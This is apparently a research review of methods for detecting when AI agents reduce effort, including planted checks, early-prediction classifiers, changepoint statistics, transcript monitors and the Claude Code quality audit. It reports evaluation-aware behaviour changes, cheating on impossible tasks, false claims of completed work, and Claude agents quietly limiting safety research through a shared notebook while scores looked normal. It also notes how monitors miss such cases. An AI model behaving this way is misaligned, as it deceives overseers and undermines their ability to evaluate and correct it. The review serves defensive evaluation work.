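A planted subtask measures the quality of the work directly, so it avoids many of these problems. For example, an evaluator could hide eight files with known bugs throughout the 80 that an agent has to review. The bugs must be easy enough that the agent finds nearly all of them when it works properly. One late miss is only weak evidence of a decline, and a few late passes don't rule one out. An agent that now reviews only 60% of files properly will still pass four late checks in a row 13% of the time (0.6<sup>4</sup>).

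The greater risk is that the agent recognises the check as a test. If it reads the planted files carefully and skims the rest, it will pass every check while its real work gets worse. Recent models often show signs of recognising evaluations, but estimates vary with the model and how recognition is measured. *SayDo* (2026) examined models' visible reasoning on hazardous robot-control tasks. Models appeared to suspect a test in 19% of cases where they gave a single response, and in 6% where they controlled the robot step by step. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash accounted for most of the cases where a model appeared suspicious. The GPT models returned their reasoning too rarely to support firm conclusions, so a low rate of stated suspicion may just mean that the reasoning was hidden.

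Looking inside the model can give higher figures. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a measure that Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts from a behavioural audit, a judge using readings of the model's internal states concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were 32% to 36%. cheema complains that Anthropic's wording makes this rate hard to interpret and that the company says little about how the behaviour changed. The audit also used scenarios designed to probe a model's conduct, which may look more like tests than a buggy file does.

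The ability to recognise evaluations isn't limited to one company's models. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models had gone within months from almost never recognising evaluations to nearly matching American models. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal states could largely distinguish evaluations from real use, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

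Whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour seems to depend on what the model thinks the test is for. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that telling agents they were being evaluated had no significant effect on their performance in safety tests, but telling them what the evaluation was testing had a large effect. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved performance in opposite directions. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small, tentative experiment that added one line saying the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while its predecessor's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The line hints at the purpose of the test, so the two results may be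 compatible.

An obvious attention check, such as "choose option B to show that you are reading", is therefore a poor choice for an agent. Ordinary parts of the job whose correct answers the evaluator already knows would be safer. The agent may still realise that the whole task is an evaluation, but it would have no easy way to tell which parts are checks. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides an open tool for measuring how easily models recognise a given benchmark as an evaluation. An evaluator could use it to compare versions of a task with and without the planted checks, to see whether they make the task easier to recognise as a test.

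### EarlyEval: predicting the result before the end

*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses the whole log instead of a few chosen indicators. It predicts whether a run will succeed and stops the run once the outcome seems clear, mainly to save money. The researchers trained two classifiers, one to predict success and the other to predict failure, on more than 21,000 finished runs from three benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified (500 real software bugs), TerminalBench (89 command-line tasks) and Toolathlon. Each classifier is a large set of decision trees that together produce a probability.

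After every step, EarlyEval recalculates several hundred features of the run so far. Some describe the text, and on SWE-bench Verified others compare the agent's work with a known solution. Behavioural features include the number of edits, the time since the last test, repeated actions, long stretches without an edit, and submitting without testing. If the probability from either of its two classifiers crosses a preset threshold, EarlyEval ends the run and records the prediction. The researchers tested the system on agents it hadn't seen by leaving one agent out of the training data at a time.

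EarlyEval's predictions were 89% to 97% accurate, counting only the runs it stopped. On SWE-bench Verified, it stopped about 35% of runs and was right about 95% of them. On the other two benchmarks, it stopped between about 17% and 28% of runs, based on the reported rates for the two classifiers. The rest ran to the end because neither classifier was confident enough.

Without the behavioural features, EarlyEval could stop only 23% of runs on SWE-bench Verified, at almost the same accuracy. But removing any one group of these features, including the group that covers stalling and submitting without testing, made almost no difference. The features overlap so much that the experiment can't show whether signs of low effort were responsible for the predictions.

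The harness also affects what normal behaviour looks like. At the thresholds the researchers recommend, the success classifier's highest precision on TerminalBench was 82.7% when the training data excluded the agent's model and 69.0% when it excluded the agent's harness. A measure tuned on one harness may therefore not work on another. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) tested a similar predictor on ten models and found no broad problem with unfamiliar ones, but two errors persisted. For GPT-5 mini, the predictor's confidence in success was about 14 percentage points too high, and for Claude Opus 4.6 its confidence in failure was about 11 points too high. Cao couldn't reproduce either error on TerminalBench, so they may be specific to one benchmark.

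Ending a run early based on a prediction could hide a late decline. If EarlyEval stops a run at step 30 because success looks certain, nobody finds out what the agent would have done at step 60. EarlyEval also needs many graded runs of the same benchmark, which don't exist for a new evaluation.

### Why an agent's confidence says little halfway through

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) seems much less encouraging. The researchers tested whether signs of an agent's uncertainty could predict failure on research tasks, where the agent searches the web to answer a difficult question. They ran five open models eight times on each of 646 questions. At every step the agent reported its confidence from 0 to 100, and the researchers also calculated the probability the model had given to the words it produced.

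They measured prediction with the *AUROC*, the same measure as the AUC in the survey experiments, but comparing failed runs with successful ones. Suppose three failed runs have confidence scores of 40, 60 and 80, and two successful runs have 70 and 90. The failed run has the lower score in five of the six possible pairs of a failed and a successful run, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. Only the order of the scores matters, so an agent that is overconfident by the same amount on every run can still get a perfect AUROC.

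Halfway through the runs, no signal had an average AUROC above 0.60. At 90% of the way through, all of them were still below 0.70, but the agents' confidence in the last step reached 0.85. Combining five signals didn't improve early prediction.

The researchers attribute this to *path switching*, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online, 87% of runs included at least one switch, with an average of 8.5 per run. An agent's confidence in a search it later abandons does little to predict whether its final answer is correct. Question difficulty was another possible explanation, since agents switch more often on hard questions. To check this for one model, the researchers grouped the questions by its success rate over eight runs each. In the hardest group, the AUROC of confidence rose from 0.49 just before the last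 switch to 0.74 five steps after it, and the medium and easy groups showed similar improvements. This supports the researchers' explanation, but an evaluator watching a live run couldn't know which switch would be the last.

In the main experiment, the researchers also asked for confidence that the next step would find something relevant, rather than confidence in the final answer. In a smaller comparison with one model, they asked about the final answer instead and found the same pattern.

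### Whether the two results conflict

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the gap.

| | *EarlyEval* | *Last Step Matters* |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Software, command-line and office tasks | Mainly web research |
| Signal | Behaviour and text, compared with past runs | The agent's own uncertainty |
| Timing | Whenever the classifier is confident | Fixed points in every run |
| Result | Accuracy on the runs it stops | Ranking of all runs |

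Accuracy figures can differ greatly depending on which runs they count. Suppose a predictor is 95% accurate on the clearest 35 of 100 runs and no better than a coin toss on the other 65. Its overall accuracy would be about 66%. A headline accuracy of 95% that covers only the clearest runs is therefore consistent with the finding that most runs are hard to predict early.

The kind of task matters too. Li, Yu and colleagues also tested three of their models on TerminalBench, where the halfway AUROC of the agents' confidence ranged from 0.66 to 0.78, compared with 0.58 to 0.59 for the same models on the research tasks. Commands in a terminal change files, so an early mistake can persist, whereas an agent that opens the wrong web page can usually leave it. Path switching was also less common on TerminalBench.

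The choice of signal may be a third reason the results differ. In another small experiment, the researchers had a second model read unfinished BrowseComp runs and look for signs of trouble, such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through the runs, its AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's own confidence, but the agent's confidence was the better predictor at the end. The results therefore don't contradict each other, but neither study tested both methods on the same runs, so it is unknown how much each difference contributed.

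Both studies are also about failure rather than reduced effort. A good predictor of failure could wrongly suggest that an agent has given up when it keeps retrying the same broken edit, since that agent is likely to fail while using plenty of its allowance. It could also miss an agent that has stopped checking its work, because that agent may be very confident.

### Detecting a change when steps depend on each other

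To find out when behaviour changed, an evaluator could run a changepoint test on any measure in the log. The simplest tests assume that if nothing has changed, the steps could have come in any order. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, explains that this assumption is hard to defend for language models that use tools, because each result becomes part of the model's next input. A failed command leads to several attempts to fix it, and reading one file leads to reading another, so similar steps come in clusters.

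Like the bunched errors described earlier, these clusters can cause false alarms. Suppose the correlation between neighbouring steps is 0.5 and halves with each further step. The variance of an average over many steps is then about three times what it would be if the steps were independent ((1 + 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 3), so 60 steps contain about as much information as 20 independent ones. A test that compares two halves of a long run and ignores this will wrongly report a change about 26% of the time instead of 5%. Searching for the best place to split the run would cause more false alarms, and so would testing many measures. EarlyEval alone has 115 behavioural features, and about six would cross a 5% threshold by luck. It is better to choose one or two measures before looking at the data.

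The self-normalised test in CODERS allows for some of this clustering, but no correction for clustering can distinguish a loss of effort from a new phase of the task. Shi and colleagues describe a 45-step run in which the agent reproduced a bug by step 20, fixed it with a single edit at step 23, and then only ran tests. A changepoint test could easily detect a real change around step 23, but the agent was checking its work, and the run succeeded.

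Xie suggests looking for a change in how the system behaves given what has just happened. For an agent, that could mean comparing its response to a failed test at step 400 with its response to one at step 40. If it investigated 18 of the first 20 failures but only 9 of the last 20, its behaviour has changed, and the number of failures doesn't explain the change. This comparison comes closer to measuring effort than the total number of tool calls does, because it counts what the agent did when there was clearly something to do. However, the later failures might have been less important or harder to investigate.

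### Pooling repeated runs

An evaluator can run an AI system on the same task many times from the same starting point. Steps within a run depend on each other, but separate runs are independent if they share no memory. The evaluator can therefore reduce each run to a single number, such as the difference between how much the system checked its work early and late in the run, and apply ordinary statistical tests to those numbers.

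Suppose an agent does an 80-page task 16 times, and on average makes 0.6 fewer checks per page on pages 61–70 than on pages 11–20. If the standard deviation of that difference across runs is 0.8, its standard error is 0.8/√16, or 0.2. The average drop is then three standard errors from zero, which would happen by chance only about 1% of the time if the agent's checking rate did not really change. This calculation works however the steps cluster within each run. The pages need to come in a different random order in each run, because otherwise the late pages may simply need fewer checks. If the order has to stay fixed, pooling the runs shows that behaviour reliably changes at that stage of the task, but not why.

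Pooling runs can mislead when some agents stop early. If 6 of the 16 runs end before page 61, the late average covers only the 10 that continued, and the evaluator should report the other 6 separately. Pooling can also hide when the changes happened, because runs that each change abruptly at different pages will look like a gradual decline when combined.

### Having another model read the transcript

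Counting an agent's checks doesn't show whether they were any good, and nobody has time to read thousands of long logs, so evaluators can have another model read them. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically have one advanced model monitor another by reviewing its actions and reasoning, but several properties that make this possible are weakening.

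A reviewer can consider context, which a simple count can't. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a model judge unfinished coding runs using criteria written for the particular task and stage. For example, browsing files may be sensible at the start of a repair but a bad sign much later. They used the judge's scores to decide which unfinished attempts to continue. With up to eight attempts per task, choosing by these scores gave one model a success rate of 67.6%, compared with 58.6% for choosing at random and 76.2% for a perfect choice. The judge captured about half of the possible improvement over random choice.

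In a separate training experiment, the judge's scores and the final tests agreed on which of two attempts was better only about 60% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of that disagreement may be useful for measuring effort, because a careful attempt can fail tests that a careless one passes. For the same reason, the final grade can't show whether a reviewer judges effort correctly.

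To look for a decline, an evaluator could cut the transcript into sections and have a reviewer assess each one separately, without knowing whether it came early or late in the run. For each section, the reviewer would list the checks the work required and identify the tool calls that carried them out. An agent's statement that it checked something shouldn't count without a matching call in the log.

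Testing such a reviewer requires transcripts in which people have already established what happened. The evaluation group METR has published one such collection, MALT, which labels agent transcripts for behaviour that undermines evaluations, including sandbagging. Evaluators can use labels for whole runs to test whether a reviewer notices that something is wrong, but they need labels for each part of a run to test whether it can find the start of a decline. They could create these by telling agents to work carefully up to a certain page and skip their checks after that, much as Goldammer and colleagues did with their conscripts. An agent that follows such an instruction may leave more obvious traces than one that cuts back on its own, so tests on these runs could overstate how well a reviewer detects unprompted declines.

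## Reports of declining effort in systems in everyday use

People who use AI agents at work often have the same kind of logs as an evaluator, and some have used them to argue that an agent has started trying less. One widely discussed example came from Stella Laurenzo, a director in the AI group at the chip company AMD. vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* reports that she filed a complaint about Anthropic's coding agent on GitHub on 2 April 2026. Its title was "Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates".

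### The Claude Code audit

*Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) presents the fullest version of the analysis. It covers 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls between 30 January and 1 April 2026, on projects that included compilers and drivers for graphics chips. The main measure is the number of times the agent read a file per edit. A careful programmer reads the file, its tests and the code that depends on it before changing anything, so a fall in this number could mean the agent was skipping this preparation.

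| | 30 Jan–12 Feb | 13 Feb–7 Mar | 8–23 Mar |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible self-corrections ("oh wait") per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

Reads per edit measures how much a system prepares for each edit, but a low figure doesn't prove carelessness. A small fix to a familiar file takes little reading, and sometimes a helper agent has already done the reading.

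The users also wrote a script to catch the agent avoiding work. It searched for more than 30 phrases, such as "good stopping point" and "should I continue?". When it found one, it blocked the agent from stopping and told it to continue. The script fired 173 times between 8 and 25 March and never before 8 March. That total is approximate, because the published categories add up to 149 and the daily counts to 176.

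Only 18 of these cases fell under "premature stopping", and another four were excuses about the session getting long. In 73 cases the agent denied responsibility for a problem, for example by describing a fault as "not caused by my changes", which is sometimes true. In 40 cases it asked permission to continue, which some users would want.

The zero before 8 March is also weak evidence. The users added each phrase after the agent had used it in an incident, so the script didn't exist while things were going well. Searching the older transcripts for the same phrases would have given a baseline. The published percentages imply about 16,000 tool calls in the first two weeks and 97,000 between 8 and 23 March. At the later rate, the first two weeks would contain about 25 matches, so a search that found none would be strong evidence that the agent's behaviour had changed.

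### A decline across weeks

The audit compares weekly averages, which, like a final score, don't show whether the agent did worse as a session went on. The logs record the order of the tool calls, so anyone who has them could sort the calls by position in the session instead of by date.

A decline across weeks can also come from changes to the product, which a company usually doesn't make during a single run. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three such changes. In one, on 4 March, the company lowered the default "effort" setting, which controls how much the model reasons before acting, from high to medium. At the high setting, the model had sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests had found medium slightly worse but much faster on most tasks. The company reversed the change on 7 April.

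The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the reasons for each edit remain available to the model. To save money, Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the program kept deleting it at every later turn, leaving only the latest block. The agent worked with less and less record of its reasons, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

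The third change, on 16 April, was an instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and, in most cases, no more than 100 words in a final reply. Nolan connects this instruction with the laziness that Laurenzo reported, but the last session in the audit took place two weeks before the change.

The table sets the weekly figures beside the changes that came early enough to matter.

| Week starting | Reads per edit | Change during the week |
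|---|---|---|
| 26 January | 21.8 (three days of data) | |
| 2 February | 6.3 | |
| 9 February | 5.2 | Model starts deciding for itself how long to reason |
| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
| 2 March | 2.5 | Lower default effort |
| 9 March | 2.2 | |
| 16 March | 1.7 | |
| 23 March | 2.0 | Bug that deletes earlier reasoning |
| 30 March | 1.6 | |

The ratio halved between early and late February, and had halved again by the end of March. Anthropic's three changes can explain only the second drop. The February entry in the table comes from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who replied to the complaint as bcherny. He said that Claude Code had switched on "adaptive thinking", in which the model chooses how long to reason, when Opus 4.6 launched. That fits the timing better, although the sharpest fall came a week later. People who replied to a later comment of his took it as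 an admission that adaptive thinking sometimes allotted too little reasoning.

The launch also complicates the comparison, because some of the earliest sessions probably ran on the previous model. If so, part of the apparent decline comes from the difference between the two models.

### Testing the audit's own explanations

benvanik blames shorter reasoning and draws attention to Anthropic's decision to hide the model's reasoning from users, which took effect between 5 and 12 March. The evidence for shorter reasoning is fairly good. Each block of reasoning comes with a coded signature, and in 7,146 blocks where both were visible, the length of the signature closely tracked the length of the reasoning (a correlation of 0.97). Signatures can therefore show roughly how much the model wrote even when the text is hidden. The estimated median fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to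 720 by the end of the month.

The same estimates suggest that hiding the reasoning did not shorten it. The median length was about 560 characters just before Anthropic began hiding the reasoning and about 600 once all of it was hidden. This supports bcherny's statement that the change affected only the display.

The audit also suggests that Anthropic may have rationed reasoning when its servers were busy. After 8 March, the typical length of reasoning varied 8.8-fold between hours of the day, compared with 2.6-fold before. But the two highest figures, for 1 a.m. and 6 a.m., are based on only 13 and 50 blocks out of nearly 10,800. Without those two hours, the variation falls back to 2.6-fold, so the published figures give almost no support to the theory.

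A bigger difficulty is that the work changed too. In February the user ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of one system. By early March the user, encouraged by the results, was running five to ten or more sessions across ten projects. The first two weeks contain roughly 1,200 edits, and the 16 days from 8 March contain about 14,900. An agent might read less per edit because the new projects involved more routine changes, or make more mistakes because nobody was supervising it as closely. The user had also lost most of the January logs, and Claude itself wrote the analysis.

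The model doing the work may also have changed. InfoQ (2026) reports a complaint on Reddit about Claude Code passing work to Haiku, a cheaper model. Anthropic's explanation doesn't address this complaint. A log that mixes two models could show a decline even if neither model's effort had fallen.

Users could have made a fairer comparison by assigning each new job at random to the old settings or the new ones, since they could turn off adaptive thinking and set the effort level back to high. Both groups would then have had a similar mix of work in the same weeks. If jobs on the old settings had returned to six reads per edit, the new settings would have been the cause of the decline. If both groups had stayed at two, the cause would have been something else, such as the new model or the new projects.

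Of the three changes Anthropic described, the deletion bug is the most likely to have caused a decline within a session. It took effect only after a session had been idle for an hour, so an analyst could check the logs to see whether behaviour got worse at that point. Work resumed after a long break might be different anyway, but the analyst could compare these sessions with ones from before 26 March, which had such breaks without the bug. The audit's data include about a week in which the bug was active.

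### Why Anthropic's tests missed the problem

Anthropic says that at first neither its staff's use of Claude Code nor its evaluations reproduced the reported problems. Two unrelated experiments, one on an internal version of the program, had made the bug harder to reproduce. The bug had also passed code reviews and automated tests, and Anthropic took more than a week to find its cause.

The instruction to be brief passed several weeks of testing too. Anthropic found the damage only when it removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both models tested. Chance can easily hide a drop of that size. If one version solves 80% of tasks and the other 77%, with 500 tasks each, the difference has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points. Detecting that difference four times out of five would take nearly 3,000 tasks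 per version, or fewer if both attempt the same ones.

This is better evidence about a cause than anything in the audit, because Anthropic changed only one line. It shows that asking an agent for less text can make its code worse, but not that the instruction made the agent stop early. A published benchmark score may also not describe the product people are using, since the company can change the instructions at any time. Anthropic said that none of the three problems affected customers who used the models directly through its API.

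### Agents that ignore a stopping rule

Changes to the product don't explain every complaint. Some people who give Claude models long jobs report that they tell the agent to continue until it meets a certain condition, and the agent checks, finds that it hasn't met the condition, and stops anyway with an excuse. When told to continue, it often makes further progress. Stopping early seems to happen most on large jobs that nobody has split into parts, and after a stretch of little improvement.

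Other users of the same models complain that the agents continue when they should stop. In one case an agent offered a plan, and the user replied only that they were busy and had to go. The agent treated this as permission and ran the whole experiment. The agents may have learned to continue in some situations and stop in others, in a way that doesn't match what users want. A general lack of drive wouldn't explain both kinds of complaint.

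*Length penalties* in training are one possible source of such a habit. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores each attempt and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If every token lowers the score, the agent does best by stopping when further work is likely to lose more points than it gains. In an invented example, 10,000 more tokens lower the score by 0.02 points. Early in the task, they also improve the expected result by 0.10, so the agent scores higher by continuing. Later they improve it by only 0.01, so the agent scores higher by stopping, even though the result would still get better. A user who asks the agent to continue until every test passes doesn't care about the penalty, but the agent may still stop where training taught it to.

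Experts consider this plausible. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Nolan that developers train models to solve problems without using too much computing power, for economic reasons. Aditya Singhal of Amazon said that human graders once preferred long answers, so models became long-winded, and developers then pushed them to be brief. Neither cited a measured penalty for a particular model. The experiment by Dang and colleagues shows that the length of training examples can make a small model more or less persistent, but it trained the model by imitation, without a penalty.

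Users report that agents stop when progress slows, as the theory predicts, but an agent that had run out of useful ideas would also stop then. Some agents make progress after a prompt to continue, which is stronger evidence because it shows they had stopped with useful work still to do.

*Running out of context* during training could teach a similar habit. If the training harness ends a run when the context window is full, an unfinished job may earn no reward, so the agent could learn to submit something before then. It might keep doing this in a harness that uses compaction, where a full window no longer ends the run. If so, stops should cluster near the apparent limit and move when the limit does. Users reported that Claude Opus 4.5 often stopped just before its context ran out, and that they saw this less often with Opus 4.6, which had a window of a million tokens. However, Anthropic's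 post on harness design describes Opus 4.5 as mostly free of the problem. Different tasks or harnesses might explain the disagreement.

Context limits can't explain all early stopping. On the largest *SkillHorizon* tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash typically quit with 96% of its tool calls unused, so its context can hardly have been close to full. A length penalty in training might explain this better, if it taught the agent to avoid tasks that looked too long.

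Graders that check only part of a task could teach agents to skip the rest. Suppose a training task has ten parts and the grader always checks the same three. An agent that does only those three gets full marks, and if the reward includes a penalty for using tokens, it earns more than an agent that does all ten. If the grader instead checked three parts chosen at random and awarded the share that passed, skipping one part would lower the score by a tenth of full marks on average. Skipping a part would then raise the agent's total reward only if the token penalty for doing it were larger than that.

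This theory predicts that agents will mostly skip work that is hard to check automatically. The Claude Code agent that claimed to have reviewed 80 files had opened only 11, yet it gave its user a full report on all 80. A grader that read only the report might have given it high marks. According to Nolan, OpenAI similarly admitted that its coding agent Codex sometimes claimed to have completed extremely difficult or impossible tasks. In one example, a user asked it to modify code that didn't exist. Both cases fit the theory, but neither shows how the models' graders worked.

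*Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model's behaviour depended on what it thought its graders wanted. The company trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek high scores, and the model often cheated on impossible coding tasks. It cheated much less when the researchers described the task as a test for cheating, often reasoning that the graders wanted restraint. Before this training, the same description had made little difference. The result is about cheating, but an agent like this might also work to the end when it expects someone to check for completeness and stop early when it doesn't.

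### Mistakes that end the work

Early stopping could also happen without any incentive in training. An agent on a long job has many chances to decide that it has finished, and one wrong decision ends the run. If it considers whether to stop 20 times and wrongly decides to stop 5% of the time, it will stop too soon in 64% of runs (1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>). If it wrongly decides to continue, it usually just does a little extra work, which the user may not notice. The agent would therefore seem to have a strong tendency to quit even if both errors were equally common.

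Asking the agent to confirm should prevent most accidental stops. If the second answer were also wrong 5% of the time, independently of the first, the share of runs that stopped too soon would drop from 64% to about 5%. *SkillHorizon* did ask for confirmation, and most of its failed runs still ended with a confirmed final answer. This suggests that accidental stops weren't the main cause, but the two answers weren't independent, because the agent could see the first when it gave the second.

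When several copies of a model work on one project, a mistake can spread through their shared notes. For example, one copy finishes its own part and writes that the whole project is complete. The next copy reads this, checks less carefully and repeats the claim. This error is less likely to be caught than a false note that work remains, which tends to get corrected when somebody looks for the work and doesn't find it. Ten copies that agree the project is complete may therefore provide no more evidence than one, because they may all be repeating the same mistake.

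### The agents that shared a notebook

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed a case in which a decision to hold back on a task spread among Claude agents through shared notes. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*, a commentary on the document, describes the case in detail. Researchers had asked the agents to find training data that would look harmless to monitoring systems but would make a model trained on it misbehave. The agents worked on their own, shared one notebook and submitted their datasets to an automated scorer. The researchers mostly followed the scores and summaries.

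One agent reasoned that it was, in effect, helping data get past safety monitoring. It accepted that this was legitimate research in a controlled setting, but decided to stop looking for new techniques and only improve the existing ones. It wrote this decision in the notebook, and later agents adopted it. The automated scores still looked normal. After three days, somebody noticed that progress was slower than expected and found the decision in the notebook.

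This case would count as sandbagging in the sense Anthropic uses for risks to its own research. It only partly fits the narrower sense of deliberately doing badly on an evaluation, because the agents were doing research, weren't aiming for a low score, and wrote their decision down where people could read it. But they deliberately reduced their effort partway through a long job and gave a reason, which makes the case quite different from a habit of finishing too soon.

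People disagree about how badly the agents behaved. thezvi points out that Anthropic had asked Claude to invent ways to make models misaligned, and doubts that a developer should want it to comply without hesitation. On that view, an agent with an objection should be free to refuse openly, and the problem was that nobody heard the objection for three days. thezvi is more concerned that nobody noticed sooner. If a company hands more of its safety research to agents, they could slow that research down without saying so, and a future group might not leave a written explanation.

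### What could have caught it sooner

The score was the wrong measure because improving old techniques can raise it as much as inventing new ones. The number of tool calls would probably have looked normal too, since the agents were still working. Planted tasks with known answers might also have missed the change, because the agents could complete any task they were willing to try.

Counting new techniques would have been more relevant. If the agents had been recording an average of four a day, at random times, the chance of a day with none would have been about 2% (*e*<sup>−4</sup>), so such a day would have been a good reason to read the notebook. A count of zero would have shown that something had changed, but the agents might have run out of good ideas rather than stopped trying, and someone would have had to read the notebook to find out which.

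Similarity between successive datasets might have worked the same way. An agent that keeps adjusting an old technique will tend to submit near-copies of earlier work, much as a bored survey respondent repeats an answer. The baseline should be the agents' own earlier submissions, because some repetition is normal in any research.

The most direct measure would have been to read the notebook daily, or have another model search it for decisions to limit the work. This could have found the entry within hours, but it depends on the agents explaining themselves. Their private reasoning is a less reliable source than it used to be. According to thezvi, the Risk Report disclosed that graders had accidentally seen models' reasoning during training, in an estimated 0.2% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6, 2.7% for Mythos 5 and 5.1% for Mythos Preview. A grader that sees the reasoning may reward a model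 for writing what the grader likes. Anthropic believes the exposure made Mythos Preview's reasoning harder to monitor, though it found no sign that the reasoning had become less truthful.

Automatic monitoring might not have caught the problem either. Anthropic has models scan many of its internal transcripts for problems, including deliberate sabotage of a task, and staff read about 50 runs a week. A second filter reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, but for two kinds of test case it also discards most of the real problems. An agent that gives a polite ethical reason and goes on with related work doesn't look much like a saboteur, so a filter could easily discard its transcript.

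Separate notebooks would also have given the researchers a basis for comparison. If Anthropic had split the agents into four groups that couldn't read each other's notes, one agent's decision could have affected only its own group, and the other three would have shown how many new techniques to expect. With a single notebook, the researchers could compare progress only with their own expectations. That comparison exposed the problem, but it took three days.

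The case partly supports one of Anthropic's safety arguments. According to the commentary *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*, the company argues that moderate slowdowns from sandbagging wouldn't do critical harm, that severe ones would be obvious at the level of a project, and that its researchers are sceptical enough of what models produce. Someone did notice the slower progress, but the agents had also written their reason in plain words. thezvi expects people to catch conscious sandbagging eventually, but is less confident about models that lack motivation, since there may be no decision to find.

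The three days in the notebook could also help test the methods described earlier. Evaluators rarely know exactly when an agent's behaviour changed, but here the first agent wrote its decision down. Someone with the full logs could run a changepoint search on the number of new techniques, the length of the reasoning and the similarity of the datasets, and see which changed near that entry. This is only one example, with an unusually clear cause, so a measure that worked here might fail elsewhere.

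### How much user reports can show

The notebook incident shows that a group of agents can reduce its effort for days while the scores look normal, and the 80-file case shows that an agent can claim work it hasn't done. Neither shows how often this happens. If an agent behaves that way in one job out of 20, companies should check everything it hands in, but if it does so in one out of 20,000, occasional checks may be enough.

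People also tend to publish the cases that went badly. Suppose 20,000 people use a coding agent heavily, and one in a thousand sees a dramatic fall in some measure because their work changed. Then 20 people will have alarming charts, even if the agent is as good as before. Laurenzo's complaint drew more than 2,200 reactions and 293 comments within days, according to vibecodehq. Many people were interested, and some may have had the same trouble, but people whose agent was working well had little reason to respond.

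The Claude Code complaints were partly right, because Anthropic confirmed changes that had made the product worse. The audit recorded the lower level of reasoning before Anthropic publicly explained it. But the audit was wrong about the effect of hiding the reasoning, and the decline it measured started before any of the changes Anthropic described.

benvanik suggests monitoring stop phrases across all users as an early warning of such problems. A sudden rise would be hard to blame on one person's projects, though it could still come from a new model that words things differently. The company could learn more by giving each change first to a random selection of users and comparing them with everyone else in the same week, because new projects and new models would then affect both groups equally. Anthropic has promised gradual releases for any change that might make its models less capable,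 along with a wider set of evaluations. If it chooses the first users at random and publishes how often agents in each group left work unfinished, outsiders would get the comparison that the audit lacked.

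## Experiments on deliberate underperformance in people and in models

When an agent does poor work in everyday use, nobody knows for certain whether it was holding back. Researchers can instead test detectors on people or models they have told to do badly, as with careless survey answers. Psychologists have done this for decades because some patients have a reason to fail. For example, someone claiming compensation for a head injury may receive more money if they do badly on a memory test.

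### Scoring worse than chance

Clinicians look for deliberate underperformance with *performance validity tests*, which seem demanding but are so easy that most people with real brain injuries pass. In the Test of Memory Malingering, the patient sees 50 drawings and then picks out each one from a pair. Fewer than 45 right normally counts as a failure. A failure means the patient's other results may be too low, but it doesn't prove intent. Roor, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Performance Validity Test Failure in the Clinical Population*, name both malingering (faking or exaggerating problems for gain) and lack of engagement as possible reasons.

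The best evidence of intent is a score worse than guessing would produce. If a test asks patients to pick the drawing they saw earlier from each of 50 pairs, someone who remembers none of the drawings should get about 25 right, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. The probability of getting 17 or fewer by guessing is about 1.6%. A patient who scores 17 therefore probably recognised many of the drawings and chose the other one, since consistently avoiding the right answers requires knowing them.

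The argument is weaker when each question has more options. With ten options, a guesser averages 5 out of 50 and gets one or none right 3.4% of the time, so only a score of zero would be as suspicious as 17 on the two-choice test. The invented System A got 8 of its last 40 five-option questions right. Guessing would be an unlikely explanation only if it had got three or fewer right, which happens to a guesser 2.8% of the time.

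Many people who fake a problem never score below chance. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that forced-choice tests in laboratory studies catch 40% to 60% of people told to feign and correctly clear about 95% of genuine performers. About 40% of feigners say they picked wrong answers on purpose. Another 45% to 50% guess how the test works and deliberately mix right and wrong answers, which puts their scores near chance. *Below-Chance Blindness* describes below-chance scores as rare even among malingerers, so a score at or above chance is little evidence of genuine effort.

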